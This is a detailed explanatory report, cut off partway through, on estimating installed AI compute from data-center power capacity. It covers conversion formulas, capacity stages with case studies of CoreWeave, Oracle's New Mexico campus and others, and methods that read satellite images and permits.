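# Data-center power capacity as a proxy for installed AI compute

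## Why AI compute is counted in megawatts, and how the conversion works

AI data centers house *accelerators*, chips built to train and run AI systems, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. Analysts would like to count these chips to measure how much computing a company or country has installed, but people outside the company usually can't. Companies do announce the power capacity of their sites, in megawatts (MW, millions of watts) or gigawatts (GW, billions of watts), so analysts estimate the number of chips from that figure.

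One gigawatt can power around a million US homes, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which launched a public database of large AI sites from the research group Epoch AI. In July 2026, the 99 sites Epoch AI covered had a combined capacity of 20.4 GW, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW.

### Why watts and not chips

AI compute is counted in megawatts partly out of commercial habit. Data-center landlords lease space by the kilowatt per month because floor space costs far less than the electrical and cooling equipment behind each server, as Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball explain in *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* (SemiAnalysis, 2024). Power also determines where the largest sites can go. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calls power the most important metric to watch, so companies have reason to announce gigawatt-scale capacity.

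Power capacity is also better documented than chip counts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that US sites normally need air-quality permits for their backup diesel generators, and that these permits list the number of generators and the capacity of each. Grid operators also publish large new loads. Epoch AI lacks specific hardware details for most sites, although Crusoe, which developed the Abilene campus in Texas that OpenAI uses, published a GPU count in its 2024 impact report, and Elon Musk has posted about xAI's two Colossus sites. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) notes that even the number of chips sold worldwide is an estimate, which Epoch AI bases on financial reports and analysts' figures.

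Even when a company announces a chip count, its power capacity may be the better number to use. The French firm Sesterce said it would build a 250 MW supercomputer with 200,000 GPUs. That is 1,250 watts per GPU, barely more than one of Nvidia's recent Blackwell GPUs needs, which leaves almost nothing for the rest of the server, the network or the cooling. Epoch AI judged it very likely that the cluster would use Blackwell chips, and its 2025 table of AI clusters keeps the 250 MW figure but lists 120,000 GPUs instead of 200,000.

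When Epoch AI marks the number of chips at a site as an estimate, it has usually divided the site's power by the power per chip. Such a count therefore can't serve as independent evidence that the power figure was right.

### Power and energy

Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which a site draws electricity, while energy, measured in watt-hours, is the total it draws over a period. A 1 GW site running at full capacity for a year would use 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh, trillions of watt-hours). Epoch AI estimates that real sites average 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance, so a 1 GW site would use roughly 5 to 7 TWh a year.

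Energy agencies mostly publish annual electricity use rather than power capacity. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centers of every kind used 485 TWh worldwide in 2025. Dividing by the year's 8,760 hours gives an average draw of about 55 GW. Their total capacity must be larger, since few sites run at their limit all year.

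Capacity and average power draw are easy to confuse, as an example in *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) shows. The paper considers a cluster of 20,480 H100 GPUs, Nvidia's main AI chip at the time. It allows 1,389 watts of computing equipment per GPU, so the cluster needs 28.4 MW of capacity. It then assumes that the equipment draws 80% of this on average, and adds 25% for cooling and electrical losses. The average draw from the grid over a year is therefore also about 28.4 MW, or 249,185 megawatt-hours in total. The two megawatt figures match only because 0.8 times 1.25 equals 1, since the capacity figure covers computing equipment alone and the average covers the whole building.

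Power capacity is the right measure for counting chips because an accelerator that sits idle half the day still needs a power connection sized for its full load. Its energy use shows only how heavily it was used.

Capacity figures also differ in status. *Announced capacity* is power mentioned in a press release or plan, whether or not there is a binding agreement for it. *Contracted capacity* is power or data-center space under a binding agreement, built or not. *Energized capacity* is what the site can draw today over a live connection, and *live IT load* is the computing equipment installed and running. The conversion works on any of these, but applying it to announced capacity gives an estimate of announced chips, not installed ones.

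### From the substation to the chip, and out again as heat

A large site gets its electricity from a transmission line, from gas turbines on its own land, or from both. The plan for Abilene was to start on gas turbines and connect to the grid later. Transmission lines run at more than 100,000 volts because a higher voltage carries the same power with less current, and losses in a wire rise with the square of the current. According to Ontiveros and colleagues, a substation on the site lowers the voltage to between 11,000 and 33,000 volts. Switchgear, a cabinet of breakers and meters, then distributes the electricity to a second set of transformers beside the data hall, the room where the servers stand. These lower the voltage to 415 volts in the United States.

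A diesel generator stands next to each of these transformers, with a switch that changes over to it if the main supply fails. The supply then splits into one branch for the computers and another for the cooling equipment. A generator needs about a minute to reach full output, so the computers' branch first runs through an uninterruptible power supply, whose batteries can typically carry the load for five to ten minutes. This unit typically wastes 3–5% of the power that passes through it. Metal bars or cables then take the electricity to the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. There, power supplies convert it from alternating to direct current, and voltage regulators set the final voltage for the chip.

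The equipment near the start of this path has more capacity than its load requires. A campus with a peak demand of 150 MW might install three transformers of about 80 MW each, two to carry the load and one spare. The IEA finds that a site relying on its own gas turbines for a steady supply must build 30–70% more generating capacity than its demand. An analyst who treated the turbines' rated capacity as the site's demand would therefore overestimate the number of chips.

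At the far end of the path sits the chip, with its *thermal design power* (TDP), the maximum sustained power for which the maker rates it. The H100's TDP is 700 watts. In the GB200, part of the Blackwell generation that followed, each GPU uses 1,200 watts, according to SemiAnalysis. Three larger quantities enclose this one:

- *Server power* is the power of the complete AI servers, including the ordinary processors, the memory and the links inside them. Nvidia sells the GB200 mainly as the NVL72, a single rack with 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors that works as one machine and draws about 130 kilowatts. A rack in a data center without AI commonly uses about 10.
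- *IT power* is the capacity for all computing equipment: the servers plus network switches, storage and management machines. SemiAnalysis calls it "critical IT power".
- *Facility power* is IT power plus cooling, electrical losses and lighting.

IT power and facility power are easy to confuse, and the gap between them is large. Epoch AI's record for Abilene in March 2026, with two buildings running, lists 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of facility power. When Epoch AI's database opened in November 2025, it tracked each site by facility power, but the field now labeled "current power" holds IT power. A site's listed power could therefore be lower in a newer entry even if the site had not changed.

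Practically all the electricity that enters computing equipment leaves it as heat, as Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues point out in *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* (2025). In a modern AI rack, liquid flowing through metal plates on the chips picks up the heat and passes it to the building's water. Chillers, which work like large refrigerators, then move the heat outdoors. Some blow outside air over their coils, while others pass the heat to a second loop of water, part of which evaporates in a cooling tower. As a rule of thumb, cooling uses 60–80% of a data center's non-computing electricity, and losses in the electrical equipment account for most of the rest.

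The industry measures this overhead by *power usage effectiveness* (PUE), which is facility energy divided by IT energy over a period, usually a year. A yearly average is the wrong ratio for converting capacities because the cooling plant must be sized for the hottest afternoon. Epoch AI therefore uses *peak PUE*, the facility's power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. Peak PUE is usually a little higher than the yearly figure.

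### The master formula

The conversion follows the same path inward and strips off one layer at a time:

**Accelerators = facility power ÷ peak PUE ÷ (TDP × server overhead × IT overhead)**

**FLOP/s = accelerators × FLOP/s per accelerator**

Server overhead is server power divided by the combined TDP of the accelerators, and IT overhead is IT power divided by server power. The bracket gives the IT power per accelerator, including its share of the power used by other IT equipment. Analysts call such a figure *all-in watts per accelerator*, but it means little unless they also state whether it covers server, IT or facility power.

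*FLOP/s* stands for floating-point operations per second, or calculations per second. The figure here is the peak on the maker's data sheet for numbers stored in 8 bits, the format that Epoch AI believes most leading training runs use. It excludes *sparsity*, a shortcut that doubles the advertised speed by letting the chip skip some multiplications by zero. To compare sites with different chips, analysts convert the total to *H100-equivalents* (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, or 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second.

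Epoch AI applies the formula site by site, starting from IT power where it can estimate that directly. SemiAnalysis sells a data-center model built from chip shipments, all-in watts per accelerator, IT power and PUE. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* works in the opposite direction, from projected server shipments to electricity demand.

### One gigawatt of GB200s

For a site with 1 GW of facility power filled with GB200-generation GPUs, Epoch AI uses a peak PUE of 1.4, a server overhead of 1.53 and an IT overhead of 1.14. Each GPU has a TDP of 1,200 watts.

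NVIDIA lists 720 × 10<sup>15</sup> 8-bit operations per second for the whole NVL72 rack, or 10 × 10<sup>15</sup> for each of its 72 GPUs. That figure assumes sparsity, so the conversion should use half of it, 5 × 10<sup>15</sup>, which is also the value SemiAnalysis lists.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power | given | 1,000 MW |
| IT power | 1,000 MW ÷ 1.4 | 714 MW |
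| Server power | 714 MW ÷ 1.14 | 627 MW |
| Power of the GPUs alone | 627 MW ÷ 1.53 | 410 MW |
| Number of GPUs | 410 MW ÷ 1,200 W | about 341,000 |
| Computing power | 341,000 × 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 1.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s |
| In H100-equivalents | 1.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> ÷ 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> | about 860,000 H100e |

Only about 41% of the power goes to the GPUs. Each GPU accounts for 1,836 watts of server power, 2,093 watts of IT power or 2,930 watts of facility power. The server figure is consistent with the roughly 130 kilowatts that SemiAnalysis reports for the rack, since 72 GPUs at 1,836 watts each come to 132 kilowatts.

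Nvidia's naming can make the count wrong by a factor of two. Strictly, a "GB200" is a module with two GPUs, so the same rack holds 36 GB200s or 72 GPUs. The count of 341,000 treats each GPU package as one accelerator. In Epoch AI's experience, people in the industry who mention 50,000 GB200 chips usually mean 50,000 GPUs, but Epoch AI checks each case against other sources.

Because the formula only multiplies and divides, an error in any factor carries through to the answer. The most basic mistake is to confuse IT power with facility power. If the 1 GW were IT power, the site would hold about 478,000 GPUs, 40% more. For example, the news report Epoch AI used for its 2025 table described Reliance Industries' planned site at Jamnagar, India, only as a one-gigawatt data center with Blackwell processors. Epoch AI entered 450,000 GPUs, estimated from the power capacity. With the factors used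 here, that estimate is about right if the gigawatt is IT power, and about a third too high if it is facility power.

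## Announced, contracted and energized capacity

The one-gigawatt example started from a given power figure. Before converting the power figure in a real announcement into an estimate of compute, an analyst has to find out how far along the site is.

Most sites go through seven stages: announcement, grid request, land and permits, a contract with a customer, construction, first delivery of electricity, and operation of the computers. The order varies. Some developers sign a customer before they hold every permit, and a site that generates its own electricity may skip the grid request. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros note in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (2026) that it can take more than four years to go from buying land to handing over a finished data center. SemiAnalysis, which published the article, sells a database of data-center projects, so it has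 a commercial interest in showing that rival counts are wrong. Its accounts of individual sites are easier to trust than its claims about its own accuracy, because the site accounts rest on dated public filings and satellite images that others can check.

### Announcements

An announcement is evidence only that someone wants to build a data center. Press releases cost almost nothing, and a developer without a customer needs publicity to find one.

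Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with the first 300 MW to open in 2026. By June 2026, Knuhtsen and colleagues had found no further news of the project and no construction in satellite images. APR Energy announced a possible 400 MW campus in Texas in June 2025, with the first phase scheduled for early 2026. At the time of the announcement, it was still looking for a developer, partners and a customer.

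The useful numbers in an announcement are the size and date of the first phase, because even a serious project may start with a small fraction of its announced capacity. In February 2025 Cloudburst announced a 1.2 GW campus in San Marcos, Texas, but it planned to have only 50 MW running by the third quarter of 2026, a date it later moved to the fourth quarter. The company broke ground in November 2025 and won county approval in April 2026. Two months later it had not started on the building's shell, so Knuhtsen and colleagues thought even the fourth quarter was too early. Some public estimates nevertheless listed the whole 1.2 GW for 2026, 24 times what the company had planned for that year.

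### Grid requests

A developer who wants grid power asks the local utility or grid operator for a connection of a given size, which then studies whether its lines and power plants can supply it. Pending requests form a queue. A place in the queue is slightly better evidence than a press release, because the developer must name a location and a load to get one.

The queues hold requests for far more capacity than the industry could build. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that in April 2026 the Texas grid operator ERCOT was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large electricity users, over 87% of it for data centers. The highest demand ERCOT has ever met is about 85 GW. Requests across the United States had passed a terawatt (1,000 GW), up from just over half a terawatt in December 2025.

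Part of the excess comes from duplicate requests. A company that needs one 500 MW site doesn't know which utility will deliver first, so it can request power from several and build where it gets the best offer. Each utility's queue then includes the full 500 MW. Several landowners may also request power for the same prospective tenant, each hoping to win the lease. Large cloud companies routinely hold land at more sites than they will use and drop many of them without announcing it.

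Other requests are speculative. Land with a grid connection is worth much more than land without one, and some firms now sell or lease such "powered land". A landowner can therefore profit from a place in the queue without a customer, financing or any intention to run a data center. SemiAnalysis classes 311 GW of the Texas requests as phantom data-center demand. If data centers account for 87% of the 410 GW requested, or 357 GW, then about 46 GW of data-center demand, roughly one-eighth, is not classed as phantom. SemiAnalysis doesn't fully disclose how it sorts the projects, so the exact share is less reliable than its rough size.

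Texas Senate Bill 6 is meant to filter speculative requests out of the queue. Applicants must document that they control the site, pay at least $100,000 for the grid study, and agree to cut their power use when the grid runs short. The fee is trivial for a serious developer. Cloudburst's campus, for example, will cost more than $10 billion, so the minimum fee is about 0.001% of its budget. The site requirement probably deters more speculative filings, since a company that files in five places now needs five sites. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that speculative filings began to slow, though in April 2026 the queue was still nearly five times the state's record demand.

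Genuine requests for power can also be delayed. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas et al., 2026) describes a pattern familiar to data-center operators. A utility says it can supply 500 MW in 2027, then postpones the date to 2029 because it can't get transformers and high-voltage breakers sooner. The developer may have put up large deposits by then, while the utility often faces no penalty for being late. In several metropolitan areas, a new connection takes seven to ten years.

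Power plants are also in short supply. The same article estimates that the US grid gains barely 15 GW of dependable capacity a year, after discounting solar, wind and batteries for the hours when they can't supply power. All new customers share that capacity, and SemiAnalysis expects data centers alone to add 21 GW in 2026.

A signed connection agreement does not guarantee that a project will be built. In PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, developers of power plants have abandoned about 24 GW of projects since 2020 after signing final agreements, mostly because of equipment delays and problems with permits and financing. This figure covers only power plants, but data centers face the same three obstacles.

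Grid queues also omit some real sites. Meta designed its Ohio campus never to connect to PJM's grid, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect well over half of new US data centers to generate their own electricity from 2028. An analyst who relied on grid requests would then overlook some of the largest sites, in addition to counting many projects that will never be built.

### Land and permits

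SemiAnalysis considers a project past its riskiest phase once the developer has at least two, and preferably three, of the following:

- control of the land, through a purchase, a long lease or an exclusivity agreement
- a defined source of power, either a grid connection or generators on order
- approved permits, for construction and, where the site burns fuel, for air pollution.

Much of this is on public record with counties and state agencies. Equipment orders are also evidence that a project is serious, though they are harder to see from outside. Makers of on-site power systems now commonly ask for a 10–15% deposit to reserve a production slot, which few speculators would pay.

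Local opposition causes many cancellations at this stage, but they remove less capacity than one would expect from the headlines. By April 2026, at least 12 states had bills to freeze data-center construction. Maine came closest to a statewide ban, but the governor vetoed it, and developers had planned less than 5 MW there. Knuhtsen and colleagues add that developers increasingly withdraw a proposal before the vote and file it again in a county more likely to approve it. The same project may therefore appear in tallies of both cancellations and new announcements.

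Opposition sometimes delays a project that has funding and a customer. One example is the campus that Oracle and the developer STACK Infrastructure plan in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, as part of OpenAI's Stargate program. Under the public schedule, construction was to start in late 2025 and operations in late 2026.

The campus was to generate its own electricity at two gas plants, East and West, and the state received an air-permit application for each in November 2025. A plant that can emit 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year counts as a major source and faces a stricter review, so the applications proposed limits of 248.90 tons for East and 249.97 for West. Officials at the New Mexico Environment Department found that East could emit up to 521 tons and West up to 388, and considered limits so close to the threshold unenforceable. In March 2026, citing about 7,155 public comments, the department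 ordered a hearing and moved its decision from April to July. The developers also had not secured their turbines. The application for West listed two models, "depending on availability for purchase".

In late April Oracle withdrew both applications and applied to use fuel cells from Bloom Energy, which would emit about 37 tons a year. The fuel cells also need gas, and the plan called for 400,000 dekatherms a day, enough for roughly 2.4 GW of electricity if the cells convert half of the gas's energy. All of that gas would come through one pipeline, which had not been built.

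The pipeline company, Transwestern, had agreed to open the line by August 15, 2026, and in January it asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission for fast-track approval. In March the state refused to let the line cross its land. In April the commission's staff objected that the state's historic preservation office had not signed off, which gave the applicants 30 days to fix the problem. They missed the deadline, and in May the commission opened a full review and demanded an analysis of routes that avoid state land. Transwestern then stated under oath that there was no workable alternative.

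SemiAnalysis moved its date for first power at the campus to 2029. On June 10, 2026, Oracle was still telling investors it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027. An analyst using Oracle's date would count the chips about two years earlier than one who had read the pipeline filings.

### Contracts and leases

A signed lease binds both sides, and the customer has usually looked at the site before committing. Listed companies also have to describe their commitments to investors, so contracted capacity is often the first stage with regular published figures.

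CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia GPUs from about 50 data centers, reports both "active" and "contracted" power. The glossary in the *Prospectus* for its March 2025 stock-market listing defines neither term, but it defines a data center as a site, or part of one, "for which we are receiving active power". Active power is therefore electricity the site already receives, which corresponds to energized capacity.

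CoreWeave appears to use "contracted power" to mean all the power it has secured by agreement, including what is already active. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, the company has 3.1 GW under contract and plans to add more than 5 GW to reach over 8 GW of active power by 2030. These figures fit together best if the 3.1 GW includes the 850 MW that was active at the time.

According to its *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), CoreWeave had about 590 MW of active capacity at the end of September 2025, out of 2.9 GW contracted. Later figures are in CoreWeave's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) and *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand* (2026). The newest are in a newsletter account of the third quarter, Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026).

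| End of | Active power | Contracted power | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | about 590 MW | 2.9 GW | 20% |
| December 2025 | over 850 MW | about 3.1 GW | 27% |
| March 2026 | over 1 GW | over 3.5 GW | 29% |
| June 2026 | 1.5 GW | about 3.7 GW | 41% |
| September 2026 | over 1.7 GW | over 4.6 GW | 37% |

An estimate of CoreWeave's chip count in September 2026 would be about 2.7 times as high if it were based on contracted power instead of active power. A fixed discount can't correct for this, because the ratio depends on how fast the company signs new contracts. In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave added over 900 MW of contracted power but only about 200 MW of active power, so the active share of contracted power fell even though more sites were running.

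The table also gives a rough idea of how long contracted power takes to come online. CoreWeave had 2.9 GW under contract in September 2025 and about 1.7 GW active a year later. At most 59% of the earlier total was therefore active by then, and less if some of the active power came from newer contracts. In May 2026 the company expected the "substantial majority" of its 3.5 GW of contracted power to be online by the end of 2027.

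Data-center landlords can deliver late even under a binding contract. Core Scientific, which was building several sites for CoreWeave, said in late 2024 that it would begin delivering them by mid-2025. It then reported permitting problems, including at its campus in Denton, Texas, and promised CoreWeave 250 MW by the end of 2025. A redesign of Nvidia's GB200 had also forced changes to the buildings. In mid-2025 the company blamed weather and construction for further delays. Satellite images from October 29 showed several Denton buildings without chillers, and Knuhtsen and colleagues concluded that Core Scientific would miss the year-end deadline.

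CoreWeave as a whole has kept to its schedule better than this supplier. In May 2026 it aimed to have more than 1.7 GW of active power by the end of the year, and it reached that target by the end of September. No single landlord supplies more than 17% of its active capacity, so a late building has a limited effect on the total. For the same reason, a company's total capacity is usually safer to convert into an estimate of compute than the promised capacity of any one of its sites.

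More than 1.3 GW of CoreWeave's contracted power is outside the United States, in countries including India, Indonesia and Spain. Global Data Center Hub notes that the company's release doesn't specify how much of it is live. The glossary also doesn't make clear whether CoreWeave counts IT power or facility power, a choice that changes the estimated number of chips by about 40%.

### Construction

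Once building starts, outsiders can follow a project in satellite images. The shell goes up quickly and is weak evidence that the site is close to running. Cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building is better evidence, because a hall can't run without it.

The most common mistake at this stage is believing the builder's schedule. Nebius, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, has its main US campus in New Jersey, with a planned capacity of 300 MW. Its developer, DataOne, had never built a data center in the United States. In March 2025, DataOne planned to deliver 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year, using precast walls and prefabricated equipment to finish the first 50 MW building in four months.

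In June DataOne moved the first delivery to August. An executive wrote on LinkedIn that late suppliers had extended the timeline from four months to six, and in September claimed that the whole 50 MW building was almost ready. Images from that month showed workers lifting only the first batch of chillers onto the roof, enough for 25 MW. Those chillers were in place by about October, and Knuhtsen and colleagues count the first 25 MW as delivered from then. An image from December 15 showed the second batch still being installed.

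The site therefore ended 2025 with roughly 25 MW energized, against the 100 MW promised. At 2,093 watts of IT power per GPU, the figure from the GB200 example, 25 MW would power about 12,000 GPUs and 100 MW about 48,000. The 25 MW figure is inferred from the number of chillers, because nobody outside the companies measured the electricity. SemiAnalysis estimates that the full 50 MW was complete in January or February 2026, ten or eleven months after the start, which it still considers very fast for the industry.

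Other causes of delay are harder to see from above. Most critical electrical equipment takes over a year to arrive, and suppliers quote three to five years for the small bushings on the device that adjusts a transformer's voltage. A missing part that accounts for a tiny fraction of the budget can delay an entire substation.

### How much of the 2026 capacity was late

During 2026 analysts disagreed about how much of the year's planned capacity would open on time. In February the research firm Sightline Climate counted 16 GW due worldwide that year, with about 5 GW under construction, and expected 30–50% of the total to be delayed. On April 1 Bloomberg used Sightline's data in an article on planned US capacity. Knuhtsen and colleagues report the US figures as about 12 GW expected, of which about 5 GW was under construction. Within days several technology sites had turned this into the claim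 that half of the country's 2026 data centers faced delay or cancellation. The investment bank Jefferies counted 24 GW due in the United States and found that builders had started work on 12 GW, or half.

Both of Sightline's totals appear with the same figure of 5 GW under construction. Either almost all of that construction was in the United States, or the 5 GW figure was compared with a total for a different region.

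Sightline listed the projects due to open in 2026 and checked how many were under construction. SemiAnalysis thinks the list consists mostly of large, publicly announced projects, including many that were never likely to open that year. It also says the count misses much of the real construction, because the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under way on sites they were building for themselves, not counting those that landlords were building for them. SemiAnalysis instead follows individual buildings through local filings and satellite images and leaves improbable projects out of its near-term forecast.

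As evidence that this works, it notes that its forecast for the end of 2026 had barely changed in six months. For North America, the forecast changed by about 1% for sites that the largest cloud companies build themselves and by less than 5% for leased sites. Its record on particular sites, such as Denton, and its correct forecast that CoreWeave would reach 1.7 GW during 2026 are stronger evidence, because a stable forecast can still be wrong. However, the successes it chooses to mention aren't a full record of its accuracy, and most of its data is available only to paying clients.

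Much of the dispute arises because Sightline and SemiAnalysis address different questions. Sightline estimates the share of announced projects that will be late, and 30–50% is plausible for those. SemiAnalysis forecasts the total capacity that will open, including buildings that nobody announced. In June 2026 Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the US total for the year at 21 GW, well above the 12 GW on Sightline's list. Even if half of Sightline's list is late, that doesn't justify halving the SemiAnalysis forecast.

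Incomplete coverage alone doesn't explain the disagreement between Jefferies and SemiAnalysis, because Jefferies's 24 GW is close to SemiAnalysis's own total. If builders had started only 12 GW, SemiAnalysis's forecast would require another 9 GW to start and finish within the year, which in most cases would mean faster construction than at the Nebius building. The two firms may define a start differently or have counted at different dates.

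The 21 GW figure is still a forecast, and settling the question would take a count of the capacity that opened. CoreWeave offers limited evidence, since its active power doubled from about 850 MW to 1.7 GW in the first nine months of 2026, but it is only one operator and an unusually experienced one.

In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) forecast that the world will add more than 50 GW of data-center capacity in 2027, about as much as existed in total at the end of 2024. Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter had called an earlier SemiAnalysis figure of 43 GW too aggressive and guessed about 25 GW. SemiAnalysis replied with satellite images of 40 campuses at an advanced stage of construction, which together are due to add over 24 GW in 2027. Most were more than half finished, with outdoor cooling and electrical equipment already installed.

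Gerstner's guess therefore looks low, since 40 campuses out of several hundred would nearly reach it. But the 50 GW forecast leaves little room for delay. SemiAnalysis counts 60 GW under construction worldwide in October 2026, some of which will open before the new year and some after 2027. To meet the forecast, builders would have to finish most of the rest on time, or start and complete new buildings within about a year. SemiAnalysis also points to binding data-center leases signed in 2026, worth just under $1 trillion according to the article's text and $1.3 trillion according to its subtitle. Both sums indicate strong demand, but CoreWeave's figures show that leased power can take years to become active.

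### From energized power to running chips

A data-center hall may still be empty when electricity reaches it. CoreWeave describes five phases of fitting out a hall: power, cooling, networking, servers and the software that manages them. New hardware also goes through *burn-in*, in which technicians run it continuously under stress so that faulty parts fail before customers use them.

In its May 2026 earnings call, CoreWeave said that fitting out a building that already has power takes one to two months on average, and that the site is typically earning revenue by the third month. The start of revenue is one of the few public signs that chips are running. The lag matters because CoreWeave is growing fast. It added nearly 500 MW of active power in the second quarter of 2026, or about 160 MW a month. If it counts power as active from the day of delivery, between 160 and 330 MW of its 1.5 GW,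 or 11–22%, had no working servers at the end of June. In the third quarter it added 200 MW, and the same calculation gives 4–8%.

CoreWeave is quick at this, and it usually has customers and equipment waiting. Elsewhere the lag depends on whether power or chips arrive first.

Power has been scarcer than chips for most of the current building boom, so companies have bought equipment before they had the power to run it. In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave brought forward deliveries and spent $14.5 billion on infrastructure, above the $11.5–13.5 billion it had planned, but kept its year-end target for active power at over 1.85 GW. Some of that equipment therefore probably lacked a building or a power connection, although the company doesn't say how much of the money went on chips. A company with chips it can't yet power owns more accelerators than its energized capacity suggests.

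Chip problems can also delay data halls. At Denton, the redesign of the GB200 changed what the building had to provide, which delayed the building too. In October 2026 Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues suggested that memory and logic chips could overtake data centers and power as the main constraint in 2027 and 2028. Rental prices already point to a shortage of working GPUs. According to Global Data Center Hub, CoreWeave's managers said that older generations rented for 30–50% more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The increase could equally reflect a lack of power or a lack of chips, since both leave customers with too few running machines.

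Based on the GB200 example, if all 50 GW in the 2027 forecast went to AI, filling it would take about 17 million GPUs if the forecast measures facility power, or 24 million if it measures IT power. Newer GPUs that draw more power would lower those numbers. If manufacturers can't supply enough GPUs, energized halls will stand partly empty and the formula will overestimate installed compute. A forecast for those years should therefore use the smaller of the number of chips the power could run and the number manufacturers can deliver.

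## Measuring a site's capacity from satellite images and permits

Operators seldom publish how much power a site can draw today, so outsiders estimate it from the equipment outside the buildings and from documents that regulators put online. Epoch AI describes its method in enough detail for others to check it.

### Cooling equipment, generators and substations

From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse or factory. Epoch AI distinguishes it by three kinds of equipment.

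Cooling units appear on the roof or beside the walls as rectangles with fans on top. They are the most useful of the three for estimating IT power because they limit how much of the computers' heat can leave the building.

Backup generators appear in satellite images as plain rectangles in long rows along the building. Their combined capacity suggests how much load the operator wants to keep running during a power cut.

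A substation limits how much power a site can draw from the grid. In the United States, substations usually look like gray slabs covered with transformers and cables, but in China they are often inside buildings. Some substations near a data center serve other customers.

Analysts can sometimes estimate a substation's capacity by comparing its size with that of a substation whose capacity is known. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives an example from xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis. The local utility had published an annotated image that listed one substation at 8 MW and a second, future one at 150 MW. A third was about as large as the second, which suggested another 150 MW. The utility later confirmed that xAI had requested 300 MW in total, half of it through the third substation.

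Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels ten meters wide, which is sharp enough to show land clearing and new roofs. Counting cooling fans requires pixels of about 30 centimeters or less. Images that sharp come from commercial satellites and cost hundreds to several thousand dollars each.

### What permits and other filings add

Air-quality permits describe the generators more precisely than images can, but a construction permit covers everything a company may build, which can be more than it has built. According to a draft from Nebraska's environmental regulator, NDEE's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), a 2023 construction permit allowed 136 main generators at Google's site in Omaha. The newer operating permit covers only the 67 that were installed, so an analyst using the construction permit would have counted about twice as many as the site had.

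In July 2026 the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment, the regulator's successor, proposed to allow another 72 main generators and 24 more cooling towers (*Westwood Solutions LLC*). The Omaha permits are in the name of Westwood Solutions rather than Google, so an analyst has to match them to Google by the address.

Companies can also install more than their permits allow. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35.

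Even an accurate generator count is an uncertain guide to load. Operators often design backup capacity to cover the site's peak, but many also install spares. The Breathe Project, a clean-air group, puts diesel capacity at US data centers at 55 GW and their electricity use in 2024 at about 200 TWh, an average draw of 23 GW. If those sites used an average of 60–80% of their power capacity, as Epoch AI estimates for AI sites, they could draw 29–38 GW at their peak, and the generators could supply 1.4 to 1.9 times that.

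At some of the largest AI sites, backup capacity instead underestimates the load because it covers only part of it. *The Role of Natural Gas in Google's Data Center Expansion* describes a campus in Texas with no grid connection. Its permit application lists 933 MW of gas turbines but only 519 MW of diesel backup. Some of the turbines are probably spares. If the developer built 30–70% more generating capacity than the site needs, in line with the IEA's finding, the load would be 549–718 MW, still more than the diesel generators could supply.

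Other documents mostly add dates, layouts and names. Applications for air permits often include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. For a site Crusoe is developing, Epoch AI has also used a tax abatement agreement, in which a local government gives up some tax revenue to attract investment. A state filing for the second building at Abilene gave December 24, 2025, as the completion date for its four data halls. The large new loads that grid operators list are also only plans.

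### The cooling model

Where Epoch AI has no reliable chip count, it usually estimates IT power from the cooling equipment, in five steps:

1. Identify the type of cooling. An air-cooled chiller has many small fans, while a cooling tower has one or a few large ones. Each unit at Abilene has 24 fans, which marks it as an air-cooled chiller.
2. Count the units and the fans on each, and measure the fans' diameter and the unit's floor area.
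3. Estimate the cooling capacity of one unit. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a regression, a formula that predicts capacity from these physical features. For air-cooled chillers it uses the number of fans. Cooling towers have a separate model.
4. Multiply by the number of units to get the site's total cooling capacity.
5. Divide by a "cooling overhead" to get IT power.

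The last step is necessary because the cooling equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. Total cooling capacity should therefore lie between IT power and facility power. As a formula:

**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

The third step is the least certain. The product specifications suggest that a unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs it. TechSpot attributes this range to fan speed, which can't be determined by counting fans.

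### Google's Omaha site

Epoch AI illustrates the model with a building in Omaha that has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. It reports a modeled cooling capacity of 210.5 MW and compares this with a permit that lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. It converts the flow into megawatts using the cooling-tower ton, the industry's unit for cooling towers.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
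|---|---|---|
| Water flow | from the permit | 144,480 gallons per minute |
| Cooling-tower tons | 144,480 ÷ 3 | 48,160 |
| Heat removed per hour | 48,160 × 15,000 BTU | 722 million BTU |
| Cooling capacity | 48,160 × 4,396 W | 211.7 MW |

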